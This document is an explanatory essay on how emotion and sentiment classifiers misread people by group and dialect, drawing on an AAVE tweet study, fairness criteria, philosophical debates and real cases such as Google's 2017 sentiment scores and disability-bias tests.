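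These tests suggest that differences between groups depend more on how much other information the model has about a person than on role-play. The differences are large when the model is given only the person's group, smaller with a photograph of a face, and hard to detect with a written description of a scene. This is an inference, because the tests used different models and tasks. The best support for it is the comparison of labels with photographs, which used the same models and events. A stronger experiment would give one model the same event with increasing detail about the person and record when the gap disappears.

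The objection is also much weaker when the model is used specifically to play personas. Researchers already use personas to simulate survey respondents and whole populations. If simulated women report sadness about events that made real women angry, the survey results are wrong, whether or not the model would make the same mistake about a woman who told it her own story.

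## Do emotion classifiers misread people who write in a minority dialect?

A classifier can react to how people write as well as to the people they mention. The sentence "I be out every Friday" does not mention race, but its use of "be" for a repeated action is a feature of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

Name swaps like those of Kiritchenko and Mohammad cannot detect this kind of bias. Researchers have to compare how often a system is wrong about each group's texts, so they need a reference label for every text. But the people who label the texts make mistakes too. For example, white readers may take "You're a fool" as an insult, though it is often banter in African American communities.

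### The Los Angeles study

The most direct evidence comes from Dorn and colleagues, who collected 5.8 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. They removed very short tweets and those with links, which left 2.7 million. A program searched each tweet for features of AAVE, such as "done" for a completed action ("she done left already"), a missing form of "to be" ("She a nurse") and certain slang words. It scaled each feature from 0 to 1 and averaged the results into a density score. These scores tended to be higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (r = 0.68, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one).

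Twelve annotators labelled a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them dense in AAVE features. They marked each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong. Three of the twelve were African Americans fluent in AAVE, and only their judgments were used for the reference labels on the AAVE-dense tweets. The labels for the other tweets, which stand for General American English (GAE), could come from any of the twelve. The researchers call the labels "silver" rather than "gold" because a group this small cannot represent a whole community.

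Ingroup annotators generally found more emotion in the tweets than the nine outsiders did, including more anger. The exception was disgust in AAVE-dense tweets, which outsiders reported more often.

The researchers tested seven systems, but three of them, including small versions of Llama and DeepSeek, agreed with the annotators barely more than would be expected by chance. The comparison of error rates covers the other four: SpanEmo, GPT-4o mini, Latimer (a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on more diverse texts) and a classifier based on RoBERTa.

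All four models wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in AAVE as in GAE, with ratios from 2.3 for SpanEmo to 2.8 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini also wrongly detected disgust 2.9 times as often in AAVE.

The pattern was reversed for joy. GPT-4o mini missed joy four times as often in AAVE tweets as in GAE tweets, and it wrongly labeled GAE tweets as joyful 1.6 times as often as AAVE tweets. Its average miss rate for joy was 9%, so it recognized most joyful tweets in both dialects.

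### Why average accuracy hid the gap

Average precision and recall showed little sign of a problem. SpanEmo's average precision was 0.33 on the whole sample and 0.35 on the AAVE-dense tweets, and its average recall was 0.82 and 0.79. GPT-4o mini's averages differed by no more than 0.02 between the two. This is partly because the figures average over several emotions, so a large change in one can have little effect on the average.

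Precision can also hide the problem for a single emotion, because it depends on how many texts really express that emotion. Dorn and colleagues do not give the number of angry tweets in each dialect, but the counts below are rough estimates based on SpanEmo's published error rates. They assume that SpanEmo found 91% of the angry tweets in each dialect, its recall for the whole sample.

| | AAVE-dense tweets | Other tweets |
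|---|---|---|
| Total | 406 | 468 |
| Angry, according to the reference labels | 190 | 55 |
| Not angry | 216 | 413 |
| Angry and labelled angry by SpanEmo | 173 | 50 |
| Not angry but labelled angry by SpanEmo | 130 | 103 |
| Precision for anger | 57% | 33% |
| False positive rate for anger | 60% | 25% |

SpanEmo's anger labels were therefore more likely to be correct for AAVE than for GAE, even though writers who were not angry were more than twice as likely to be labeled angry if they wrote in AAVE. Based on the same counts, GPT-4o mini's false positive rates were about 7% for GAE and 20% for AAVE.

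The estimate also suggests that ingroup annotators found anger in nearly half of the AAVE-dense tweets but only about one in eight of the others. The density score counts some profanity as a feature of AAVE, so the AAVE-dense half of the sample probably contains more heated tweets than everyday AAVE does. The difference therefore doesn't mean that AAVE speakers are angrier. The systems were right to label more of the AAVE-dense tweets as angry, but they applied that label to too many of the calm ones.

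### Profanity and reclaimed words

Dorn and colleagues suspect that the systems misjudge words that are offensive in some settings but not in others. For example, "his ass" in "I divorced his ass" can simply mean "him". Many AAVE speakers also use a form of the n-word in a neutral or friendly way. The researchers connect such language with augmentation, in which speakers add words to make a remark more entertaining, as when "Get out of bed" becomes "Get your lazy behind out of bed".

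To test this idea, they used regression to estimate how strongly each feature of AAVE was related to the labels from each annotator and model. For the n-word, the average strength was 0.17 among ingroup annotators, 0.29 among outsiders and 0.20 among the models. For "ass" used as a pronoun or for emphasis, it was 0.17, 0.21 and 0.24. The n-word was therefore related much more strongly to the outsiders' labels than to the ingroup's, but only slightly more strongly to the models' labels than to the ingroup's. These averages include only the statistically significant results, which tends to exaggerate them.

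Profanity explains SpanEmo's anger labels better than it explains GPT-4o mini's. The measured features of AAVE together accounted for 27% of the variation in SpanEmo's anger labels, compared with 20% for ingroup annotators' labels and 17% for GPT-4o mini's. Yet GPT-4o mini had the highest ratio of false anger, so something else must also have influenced its labels.

The four models' predictions also agreed more with outsiders' labels than with ingroup annotators' labels for anger, joy and disgust, though not for love. Outsiders found less anger overall than the ingroup did, so the closer agreement on anger comes from which tweets were marked as angry rather than from a general tendency among outsiders to see anger.

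### Predicted anger by neighbourhood

The researchers also ran SpanEmo, the RoBERTa classifier, Llama and DeepSeek on all 2.7 million tweets and compared the predictions with census data. All four predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents, with a median correlation of 0.27. The correlation between predicted anger and the share of White residents was negative and stronger, at −0.51.

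With a correlation of 0.27, the share of African American residents accounts for about 7% (0.27 squared) of the variation in predicted anger between neighbourhoods. This is enough to matter to anyone who uses such predictions to map a city's mood. The correlation for joy, −0.10, is too weak to rely on, because one of that size could easily arise by chance with only 272 neighbourhoods.

The labelled tweets are much better evidence of misreading than the map. The correlation does not show how much of the predicted anger was false, because nobody labelled tweets from every neighbourhood. People in some neighbourhoods may have had more to be angry about, and even a perfect classifier would predict more anger there. A tweet's location shows where somebody posted it, not who they were. Llama and DeepSeek did so badly on the labelled sample that their agreement with the other two models adds little.

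### How reliable are the reference labels?

The labels for AAVE come from three people, and only one or two of them labeled each AAVE-dense tweet. Agreement among all the annotators was low, with an average kappa of 0.32 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But the ingroup annotators agreed much more about anger, with a kappa of 0.71, so the main finding is based on the most reliable labels in the study.

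Another weakness is that different people labelled the two dialects. If ingroup annotators find more emotion in any text, some of the difference in error rates could come from the annotators instead of the systems. For anger, this would make the gap in false labels look smaller, because the more tweets annotators consider angry, the fewer of the systems' anger labels count as false. For sadness, it could help create the gap. SpanEmo missed sadness 3.1 times as often in AAVE, but ingroup annotators reported more sadness than outsiders did. They also disagreed sharply about sadness in 26 tweets, and the researchers counted it as present in those tweets.

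Counting profanity as a dialect feature makes it hard to separate the effect of AAVE grammar from that of swearing. A comparison with GAE tweets that contain as much profanity would help. Slang has also changed since 2014, and the systems were small even by the standards of 2025, when the study appeared.

Even a reader from the same community may not know what the writer felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social media users to label the emotions in their own posts. For each of the 729 posts, they then recruited three annotators who matched the writer in age group, gender and race, and three who differed in at least two of these. They scored the annotators' labels against the writers' own using F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. Matching annotators scored 0.32 and the others 0.28. The combined vote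 of five large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.40.

Annotators who resemble the writer therefore have a small advantage, but their labels are still far from the writer's own. The study had too few posts to show whether the advantage is larger for Black writers, and it did not examine dialect. Its results support Dorn and colleagues' use of ingroup annotators, but also suggest that some of the systems' predictions counted as errors in Los Angeles may have matched what the writer meant.

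### Other tests of African American English

Translating a text between dialects avoids some of these problems, because the two versions should express the same feeling. Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, compared AAVE texts with standard English versions that had the same intent. Sentiment classifiers rated the AAVE versions as more negative. The comparison does not require an annotator to judge each emotion, but it assumes that the translations keep the tone of the originals. One of the classifiers was trained on film reviews and had no neutral option.

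*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) found that the size of the difference depends on the type of tool. VADER and TextBlob, which use word lists, showed only a mild bias against utterances with African American English expressions. Flair, which uses machine learning, rated these utterances more negatively in some datasets. The machine learning tools were also more biased than the word lists in interviews. Both studies measured sentiment, so they support the general direction of the Los Angeles results but not the specific finding about anger.

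### Other varieties of English and second-language writers

Sentiment classifiers also make more mistakes with Indian English than with Australian or British English. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Google reviews and Reddit comments in all three varieties and had a native speaker of each label them as positive or negative. They then fine-tuned nine models separately on each variety. On reviews, the average F1 was 0.94 for Australian English, 0.86 for British and 0.64 for Indian. On Reddit comments, it was 0.78 for both Australian and British English and 0.69 for Indian.

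The Indian reviews were shorter, averaging 44 words compared with 64 and 72, so they gave the models fewer clues. A shortage of labelled reviews doesn't explain the gap, since there were 1,648 Indian reviews for training and only 946 Australian ones. A few failed training runs could also have lowered the averages. Qwen 2.5, one of the largest models, averaged 0.45 on reviews, about what a system would score by calling every review positive. The scores also don't show whether the models mistook positive texts for negative ones or the reverse.

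There is less evidence about emotion for people who write English as a second language. French speakers tend to choose English words that resemble French ones, such as "fatigue" instead of "weariness". In *Mitigation of Unintended Biases against Non-Native English Texts in Sentiment Analysis*, Zhiltsova, Caton and Mulwa (2019) put such pairs into a template from the Equity Evaluation Corpus and scored the sentences with four word-list tools. SentimentR gave different scores to 133 of 292 French pairs, and TextBlob to only about 20. None of the tools showed a significant difference for Italian. Second-language writing differs in much more than its nouns, and near-synonyms such as "deficit" and "shortage" may not have exactly the same tone.

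Scores from real writing can be just as hard to interpret. *Using Sentiment Analysis to Investigate Peer Feedback* (2025) found that, in online computer science courses, non-native English speakers' comments on other students' work scored as more positive than native speakers' comments. The sentiment tool may have misread them, but the non-native speakers also viewed peer feedback more favourably, so they may have written kinder comments.

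Research on newer models mostly concerns stereotypes and attitudes rather than emotion labels. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted typical learner errors into prompts and found that models then gave more stereotyped answers about gender, race and religion. The effect grew with the number of errors and was largest for wrong prepositions. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) compared emails by learners of Japanese with versions rewritten by native speakers. Native readers judged the learners' emails more negatively, and six language models did the same to a lesser degree.

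Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, studied Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that developed among young people in multicultural cities and borrows words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan Arabic. They had models assign Straattaal and standard Dutch words to one of two names, such as Mohamed or Thomas. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every choice fits the stereotype, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. The high scores show that some recent models link a way of speaking with a migration background. Showing that these models also misread what Straattaal speakers feel would require a test like the one in Los Angeles.

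Older writers have also received little direct study. Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, took 121 sentences from a community of older bloggers and replaced "old" with "young". Across 15 sentiment tools, the odds of a positive rather than a neutral score were 66% higher for the "young" versions. Because the test changed only the age mentioned in each sentence, it shows a bias against the word "old" but doesn't show whether the tools misread older people who write about something else.

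## When is a difference in predicted emotion unfair?

Tests can show that a system's predictions differ between groups, but whether the difference is unfair is a moral question. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) found that researchers often skip this question. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology, 15 of them about sentiment analysis. They found no apparent moral concern behind the work in 32% of the papers, and another 16% gave only a vague motivation or none. They called on researchers to state which of a system's behaviours are harmful, how, to whom and why.

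The survey lists Kiritchenko and Mohammad's finding that African American and European American names get different intensity scores among the results that researchers treat as self-evidently biased. Their paper does partly explain the harm, with its example of a customer support line where the angry woman waits longer. But its swapped sentences cannot detect that kind of bias. Such mismatches between the harm described and the bias measured were common in the surveyed papers. Thirty papers raised concerns about the unfair distribution of things such as jobs or credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

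Three standards of fairness are common in this field. The first requires that changing only the group term does not change the prediction. The second requires that every group receives each label at the same rate, and the third requires that the system makes mistakes at the same rate for every group.

### Changing only the group term

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, put the swap standard into a formula. If f(x) is the score for a text x, and x′ is the same text with a different group term, then a fair system satisfies

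|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text and every swap, where ε is a small tolerance. They worked on software that detects toxic comments. One such system rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%.

The standard is strongest for a pair such as "Lakisha feels angry" and "Ellen feels angry". Nothing in the text justifies scoring the two women differently, so a system that does must be relying on the name.

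Another example is the invented sentence "Someone sprayed 'Muslims out' on the school gate, and the Muslim teacher had to walk past it." If "Christian teacher" replaces "Muslim teacher", the slogan no longer targets the teacher. A higher fear score for the Muslim teacher would therefore be justified, as with the Black rider who sees members of the Ku Klux Klan.

Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. In their example, people often use "That's so gay" as an insult online, but not "That's so straight". They warn that demanding equal predictions for such pairs can harm the more vulnerable group. They know of no perfect rule for finding these pairs, so they concentrated on comments that human raters had judged harmless, where attacks on a group are less likely. Emotion researchers have no equally convenient filter, so somebody has to decide for each sentence whether group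 membership is relevant to the event.

A developer could fully meet the swap standard by replacing every group term with the same placeholder. The system would then treat the two teachers alike, which is the wrong result. It could still infer the group from other words, such as "church" and "temple" in "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple".

Most fairness tests nevertheless reward this kind of blindness. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classified 32 as based on treating all groups alike. Their alternative has 16,000 questions, half of which require the model to distinguish between groups and half of which require it not to. One question concerns a clothing shop that bans headwear. American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the shop has a much better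 case for forbidding an employee to wear a baseball cap than a hijab. Both halves are necessary, because a model that always distinguished between groups would do well on the first half alone. The Equity Evaluation Corpus has no counterpart to the first half, so a system that ignored names and gender entirely would get a perfect result.

### Equal label rates and equal error rates

Real messages by different people have no swapped version to compare. Suppose groups A and B each send 100 messages, of which 40 from group A and 20 from group B are angry. In each group, a classifier catches 90% of the angry messages and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

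| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry messages | 40 | 20 |
| Angry and flagged | 36 | 18 |
| Not angry but flagged | 6 | 8 |
| All flagged messages | 42 | 26 |
| Share of flagged messages that are angry | 86% | 69% |

The error rates are equal, but the demographic parity ratio is 26/42, or 0.62, below the 0.80 threshold that Kadan and colleagues use. A perfect classifier would have an even lower ratio of 20/40, or 0.50.

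Raising the ratio above 0.80 means adding mistakes, which would not treat anyone more fairly. The developer could make the classifier flag eight more calm messages from group B, which would double that group's false positive rate to 20%. Or the developer could make it miss ten more angry messages from group A, so that it caught only 65% of that group's angry messages.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject equal label rates for this reason and because the rates can match even if the system is accurate for one group and inaccurate for the other. In the example, a classifier could flag the right 40 messages in group A and 40 random messages in group B, and its ratio would still be 1.

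"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposes a fairness criterion called equalized odds. The system should flag angry messages at the same rate in every group, and the same should be true of the rate at which it wrongly flags other messages. A perfect classifier always meets this criterion, even if angry messages are more common in some groups than in others.

An alternative to equal error rates is equal predictive values, which means that a given label is equally likely to be correct for each group. The last row of the table shows that an anger label is right 86% of the time for group A but only 69% of the time for group B. Hinsch argues in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that equal predictive values are the only formal test of whether a computational procedure discriminates. On that view, the classifier in the table is unfair even though its error rates are equal.

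The two demands conflicted in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that mathematicians and computer scientists then proved that no imperfect system can meet both demands when the groups differ in how often the predicted event occurs.

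In emotion detection, the group that is worse off can depend on the measure used. In Los Angeles, SpanEmo's false positive rate for anger was higher for AAVE, but on the earlier estimate, its predictive value (another name for precision) was lower for General American English. The false positive rate is the chance that a calm writer will be labeled angry. Predictive value is the chance that an anger label is correct, which matters to a reader deciding whether to believe it. If the complaint is that the system wrongs writers, the false positive rate is more relevant.

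### Can unequal error rates be fair?

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that they can. In his thought experiment, each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts heads if the labelled chance is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads as often as their labels suggest, so each room has ten heads and ten tails.

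The algorithm wrongly predicts heads for three of the ten tails in room A and four of the ten in room B. It misses one of the ten heads in room A and four of the ten in room B. No one has a complaint, because the algorithm never considers which room a person is in. The coins in room B are harder to predict. The example rules out ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden examines as requirements for fairness. The exception is calibration, which requires that a given score correspond to the same probability in every group.

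Men's posts on TalkLife may resemble room B, if men really do give fewer clues to what they feel.

Hedden concedes that his rooms lack the history of real social groups, and critics think this matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve that accuracy without making predictions unreasonably worse for others. By this standard, the false predictions of anger in AAVE in the Los Angeles results are unfair if developers could have reduced them within that limit, for instance by using labels from people who speak the dialect. Lippert-Rasmussen questions whether fairness requires calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, he points out that people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and he sees no obvious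 reason to judge algorithms differently.

A middle position treats unequal errors as evidence of unfairness rather than unfairness in itself. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, takes this view of group differences in the balance between false positives and false negatives. Hedden accepts that the criteria he rejects may have the same use. This position seems right for emotion software. A gap in error rates should prompt a search for its cause, which could be a stereotype, a shortage of examples or less explicit writing. A gap in label rates is much weaker evidence, because it appears whenever the groups really differ.

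### Why matched pairs avoid the conflict

The share of messages that a classifier flags depends on three numbers:

share flagged = p × (share of angry messages caught) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate)

Here p is the share of messages that are really angry. In the example, p was 0.4 for one group and 0.2 for the other, so equal error rates produced unequal label rates. In a set of matched pairs, both sentences in each pair have the same correct answer, so p is the same for both groups. If each group had 40 angry sentences, the same classifier would flag 42 in each group, and its labels would be equally reliable for both.

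A system that gives both sentences in every pair the same label therefore meets all three standards. But a system can achieve parity without doing this. For example, a classifier could flag 42 sentences for each group, with 36 correct flags for one group and 30 for the other. Its parity ratio would be 1 despite the difference in accuracy.

The philosopher Beigang would apply the same idea to people by comparing members of two groups who are otherwise alike, a proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes. Critics reply that race and sex cannot be separated from the rest of a person's life. If schools and families steer boys towards mathematics, a man and a woman with the same mathematics degree may not be alike in the relevant way. Sentences are easier to match than people because the researcher changes only a word.

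Avoiding the conflict also depends on the correct answer staying the same. It changes for the two teachers at the school gate, so the conflict returns. Garg and colleagues note that passing the swap test does not guarantee equal error rates on real texts, because groups may appear in different contexts. Suppose a set of news reports mentions one religion mostly in stories about attacks and another mostly in stories about holidays. A system could ignore the names of both religions and still classify the holiday stories much more accurately.

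### The case for using group averages

If groups differ on average in what they feel or how they express it, a system that ignores the difference discards information. In *Differences that make a difference*, Hinsch (2022) observes that profiling, the use of visible traits to predict hidden ones, is a universal feature of human thought.

The argument for taking a speaker's group into account is strongest when groups differ in how they express emotion. "I divorced his ass" can be a neutral remark in African American Vernacular English. A reader who knows the dialect will understand the remark better, and be less likely to mislabel it, than one who applies the same rules to everybody.

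It is also valid, up to a point, for differences in feeling. Let the groups again differ as in the table, with anger in 40% and 20% of messages. Someone writes "Fine, do what you want", and suppose that angry people are three times as likely to write this as people who are not angry. The odds of anger are the group's odds multiplied by three:

group A: (40/60) × 3 = 2, a probability of 67%

group B: (20/80) × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43%

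An accurate predictor would label the message angry when it comes from one group but not the other. If the message were "I am furious about this", and angry people were 100 times as likely as other people to write it, the probabilities of anger would be 99% and 96%. Group averages therefore matter less as the text becomes less ambiguous, and hardly matter once it is clear, so they cannot justify a large gap for "Lakisha feels angry".

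The defence also works only if the averages are true. The emotions that language models attributed to men and women did not match what people had reported, so that difference cannot be defended as accurate.

### The claim to be judged as an individual

Even an accurate group average can misdescribe an individual. Hinsch imagines an employer who expects young women to leave their jobs for family reasons, and a candidate who has never considered doing so. The candidate replies, "Don't judge me by my group!" An angry woman who writes "Fine, do what you want" could make the same objection to a system that labeled her sad because most women who sent such messages were sad.

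*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) calls the ideal behind this reply individualized justice, which holds that people deserve to be assessed case by case as unique individuals. American law partly supports this ideal. Starr writes in *Statistical Discrimination* (2023) that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let generalizations about groups justify otherwise illegal discrimination against individuals. Starr adds that such practices are still widespread, including medical algorithms that make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms.

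It is hard to say what individual treatment requires. Reading any emotion depends on generalizations, so individual treatment cannot mean avoiding them. Liu and Liang (2020), in *What It Means to Respect Individuality*, discuss someone who calls another person "sweetie". The word is evidence that the two are a couple only because people who use it usually are, even though it looks like individual evidence. Similarly, "furious" indicates anger because most people who write it are angry.

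Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that treating people as individuals requires respecting their autonomy, which is compatible with generalizing about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes the position as permitting generalizations about race or sex as long as one also attends to how a person's own choices set them apart. A writer exercises autonomy in choosing her words, but not in belonging to a sex or race. A system would therefore fail the requirement if it let her sex outweigh her words, but not if it used her dialect to understand them.

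One can also argue for ignoring accurate information altogether. Airport security scans everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. The philosopher Frederick Schauer uses such cases to argue that equality sometimes requires treating different people the same. On these grounds, a developer could accept slightly lower accuracy on ambiguous messages so that nobody gets an emotion label because of their sex.

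Some philosophers hold that a belief can wrong a person even if no one acts on it. Hedden mentions the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner at a Washington club in 1995. A woman there took him for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Many people find her assumption objectionable even if most Black men in the building did work there. If they are right, an emotion label can be unfair even when it is statistically reasonable and leads to no decision.

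### Who decides what a text expresses?

Equal error rates and the accuracy defence both require a correct answer to compare each prediction with. Hardt and colleagues developed their standard for outcomes such as whether a borrower repays a loan, which a bank can eventually check. Readers usually decide which emotion is correct for a message, and they may disagree.

Who labels the messages can change whether the same classifier counts as fair. Suppose outsiders labeled 40 of group A's messages as angry, but readers from the writers' own community consider ten of these to be banter. The classifier had flagged nine of the ten. By the community's labels, 30 messages are angry, and the classifier caught 27 of them, which is still 90%. But 70 messages are now calm, and it flagged 15 of them. The false positive rate for group A therefore rises from 10% to 21%, about twice the rate for group B,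 which is still 10%.

Annotators' labels can depend on their instructions as well as their background. The survey by Blodgett and colleagues describes an experiment in which annotators were significantly less likely to call tweets with African American English features offensive if the researchers had first told them about possible dialect differences. Blodgett and colleagues therefore treat the choice of labels and annotators as part of the moral question, not as a technical step that comes before it.

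Whose judgment should count as correct depends on the system's purpose. If the system is meant to detect what a writer felt, the writer's own report is the best standard. If it is meant to predict how a message will come across to its recipient, the recipient's view is relevant even when it is prejudiced. Developers can't determine which predictions are errors until they specify which of these they want.

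### How a misread emotion changes a complaint

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) describes testimonial injustice, in which a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her account gives a reason to care about misread emotions even when nobody loses a job or a loan.

Her example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects that Tom Ripley is behind the disappearance of her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf. Her evidence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, is that Ripley has rings that Dickie had told her he would never take off. Dickie's father replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." In a later essay, Fricker says he misperceives Marge as hysterical and lovelorn. He treats her reasoning as a symptom of her feelings, and so ignores the rings.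 For Fricker, this insults Marge specifically as a knower, someone who can have knowledge and pass it on.

An emotion label can have a similar effect because emotions differ in what they imply about the world. For example, a woman might write, "My manager gave my shifts away again and didn't tell me." If she is angry, she is accusing the manager of treating her wrongly, and a reader would naturally want to find out whether he did, whereas if she is sad, she has suffered a loss, and a reader would naturally comfort her. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues connect anger with a desire for justice and a sense of what one deserves. A system that labels women's anger as sadness therefore hides their accusations, even though it doesn't change their words.

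Labelling joy as anger does a different kind of harm. A tenant who writes "They finally fixed the lift, I could scream!" may be delighted, but the label makes her look hostile. If her cheerful messages are regularly labelled angry, her real complaints no longer stand out. Someone who relied on SpanEmo's labels for AAVE could easily conclude that the writers are always angry, and attribute their next grievance to temperament. The stereotype of the angry Black woman works in the same way, by attributing her anger to her temperament instead of to what happened to her.

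A higher predicted anger score can help or harm a group. People may take an angry complaint seriously as a claim of injustice or dismiss it as a display of temper. To tell who has been wronged, we need to know how people will interpret the label as well as which group scores higher.

Fricker's account fits software imperfectly because it concerns prejudiced hearers, and a classifier neither believes nor doubts anyone. The hearer is the employee who reads the label, and that employee may not be prejudiced. The writer can still lose credibility because of a stereotype, but the stereotype came from the training data or the annotators rather than the hearer. The argument also applies only when someone attends to an individual message. A company that only counts emotions across thousands of posts does not disbelieve any particular writer, although it may still underestimate how many of its customers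 have a grievance.

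## What harm can it do in systems that are in use?

A biased emotion score harms people only when somebody acts on it or believes it. If a company answers a woman's complaint late because its software underrated her anger, she suffers harm by allocation, which means missing out on a service or an opportunity. If the company's annual report describes its disabled customers as unusually dissatisfied only because the software reacted to the word "blind", the harm is by representation. No particular customer has lost anything, but readers of the report get a false picture of the group. That picture may later lead to a bad decision, and so to harm by allocation as well.

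### Google's sentiment service in 2017

Google opened a public test version of its Cloud Natural Language service in July 2016. A developer sends it a text and gets back, among other things, a sentiment score from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). According to PinkNews' *Google's new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* (2017), Google recommended the service for tracking how people on social media feel about a product and for interpreting customer conversations.

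Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017) describes what happened when a journalist trying out the analyzer for a project typed in simple sentences about identity. "I'm Christian" got a positive score and "I'm a Sikh" a more positive one, but "I'm a Jew" came out slightly negative. Sentences about being homosexual or being a gay black woman were also negative, while one about being a dog was neutral. Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) reports that a free version of the service scored "I'm straight" at 0, "I'm gay" at −0.2 and "I'm homosexual" at −0.4.

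None of these sentences expresses a feeling, yet a score of −0.4 is a fifth of the whole scale below neutral, far more than the average gaps in the 2018 competition. These few striking sentences show that a large company was selling biased scores, though not how the service treated each group in general. The journalist also found that the service reliably scored names and genders as neutral, so a test like the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which varies only names and gendered phrases, might have missed the bias.

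Google apologized and told Motherboard that it would correct this specific case and was working on its models more generally. The journalists documented the scores but not how Google's customers used them. In the uses Google advertised, though, a customer who mentioned being gay in a review would likely lower the review's score, whatever they thought of the product.

### Sentences about disability

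In *Automated Ableism*, three researchers at Pennsylvania State University report a more systematic test from 2023. They chose six tools with high citation and download counts: four sentiment tools (VADER, TextBlob, Google's service and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT) and two versions of Toxic-BERT, which rates how toxic a comment is. They describe all six as services, but only Google's is a hosted service, and the others are software that anyone can download.

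*Trained AI models exhibit learned disability bias, IST researchers say* (Fetzer, 2023) quotes the study's first author, who warns that organizations that outsource their AI work may use biased models without knowing it. This could happen with TextBlob, which scores "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0.00 and "My neighbour is a blind person" at −0.50, because a company that looks only at averages would never see either sentence.

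The researchers began with Reddit and Twitter posts about disability. They replaced "disability" and "disabled" with more specific terms, then compared the scores with those for the same posts without any group term. The posts without group terms scored about neutral, so the researchers attribute the negative scores to the tools rather than the conversations. DistilBERT's average score was −0.44 with clinical terms such as "visual impairment" and −0.12 with terms such as "non-disabled". The original Toxic-BERT gave posts with everyday terms such as "deaf" and "blind" an average toxicity of 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.08 for the non-disabled terms. If a forum hid every comment scoring above 0.5, it could hide many harmless remarks about being deaf or blind.

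They then used the BITS template sentences. The table shows how much the average score changed when a sentence included each kind of term.

| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday disability terms | Terms for non-disabled people | Ordinary adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Google | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
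| Toxic-BERT, original | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Toxic-BERT, "unbiased" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A negative number for the sentiment tools means that the term made the sentence score as more negative, and a positive number for Toxic-BERT means that it made the sentence score as more toxic.

VADER and TextBlob are sensitive to different words, probably because their word lists differ. The clinical terms contain words such as "disorder" and "loss", which are negative in most other contexts. A company could therefore get opposite impressions of the same customers if it changed tools, or if the customers wrote "deaf" instead of "hearing loss".

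The researchers conclude that all six tools are significantly biased against disabled people. The test gives only weak evidence of this for Google's service, because clinical terms lowered its scores by 0.04, while ordinary adjectives, including "good" and "great", lowered them by 0.05. The test doesn't show that Google had fixed the problem of 2017, because its sentences don't mention religion or sexuality.

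### From a score to a decision

In a customer-service queue, software scores each incoming message and staff answer the messages in order of score. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's angry caller is hypothetical, but companies do analyse customers' emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 case in which the Hungarian data protection authority ruled against Budapest Bank for using AI to recognize the emotions of staff and customers. However, the bank analysed voices, and the ruling was about data protection rather than differences between groups.

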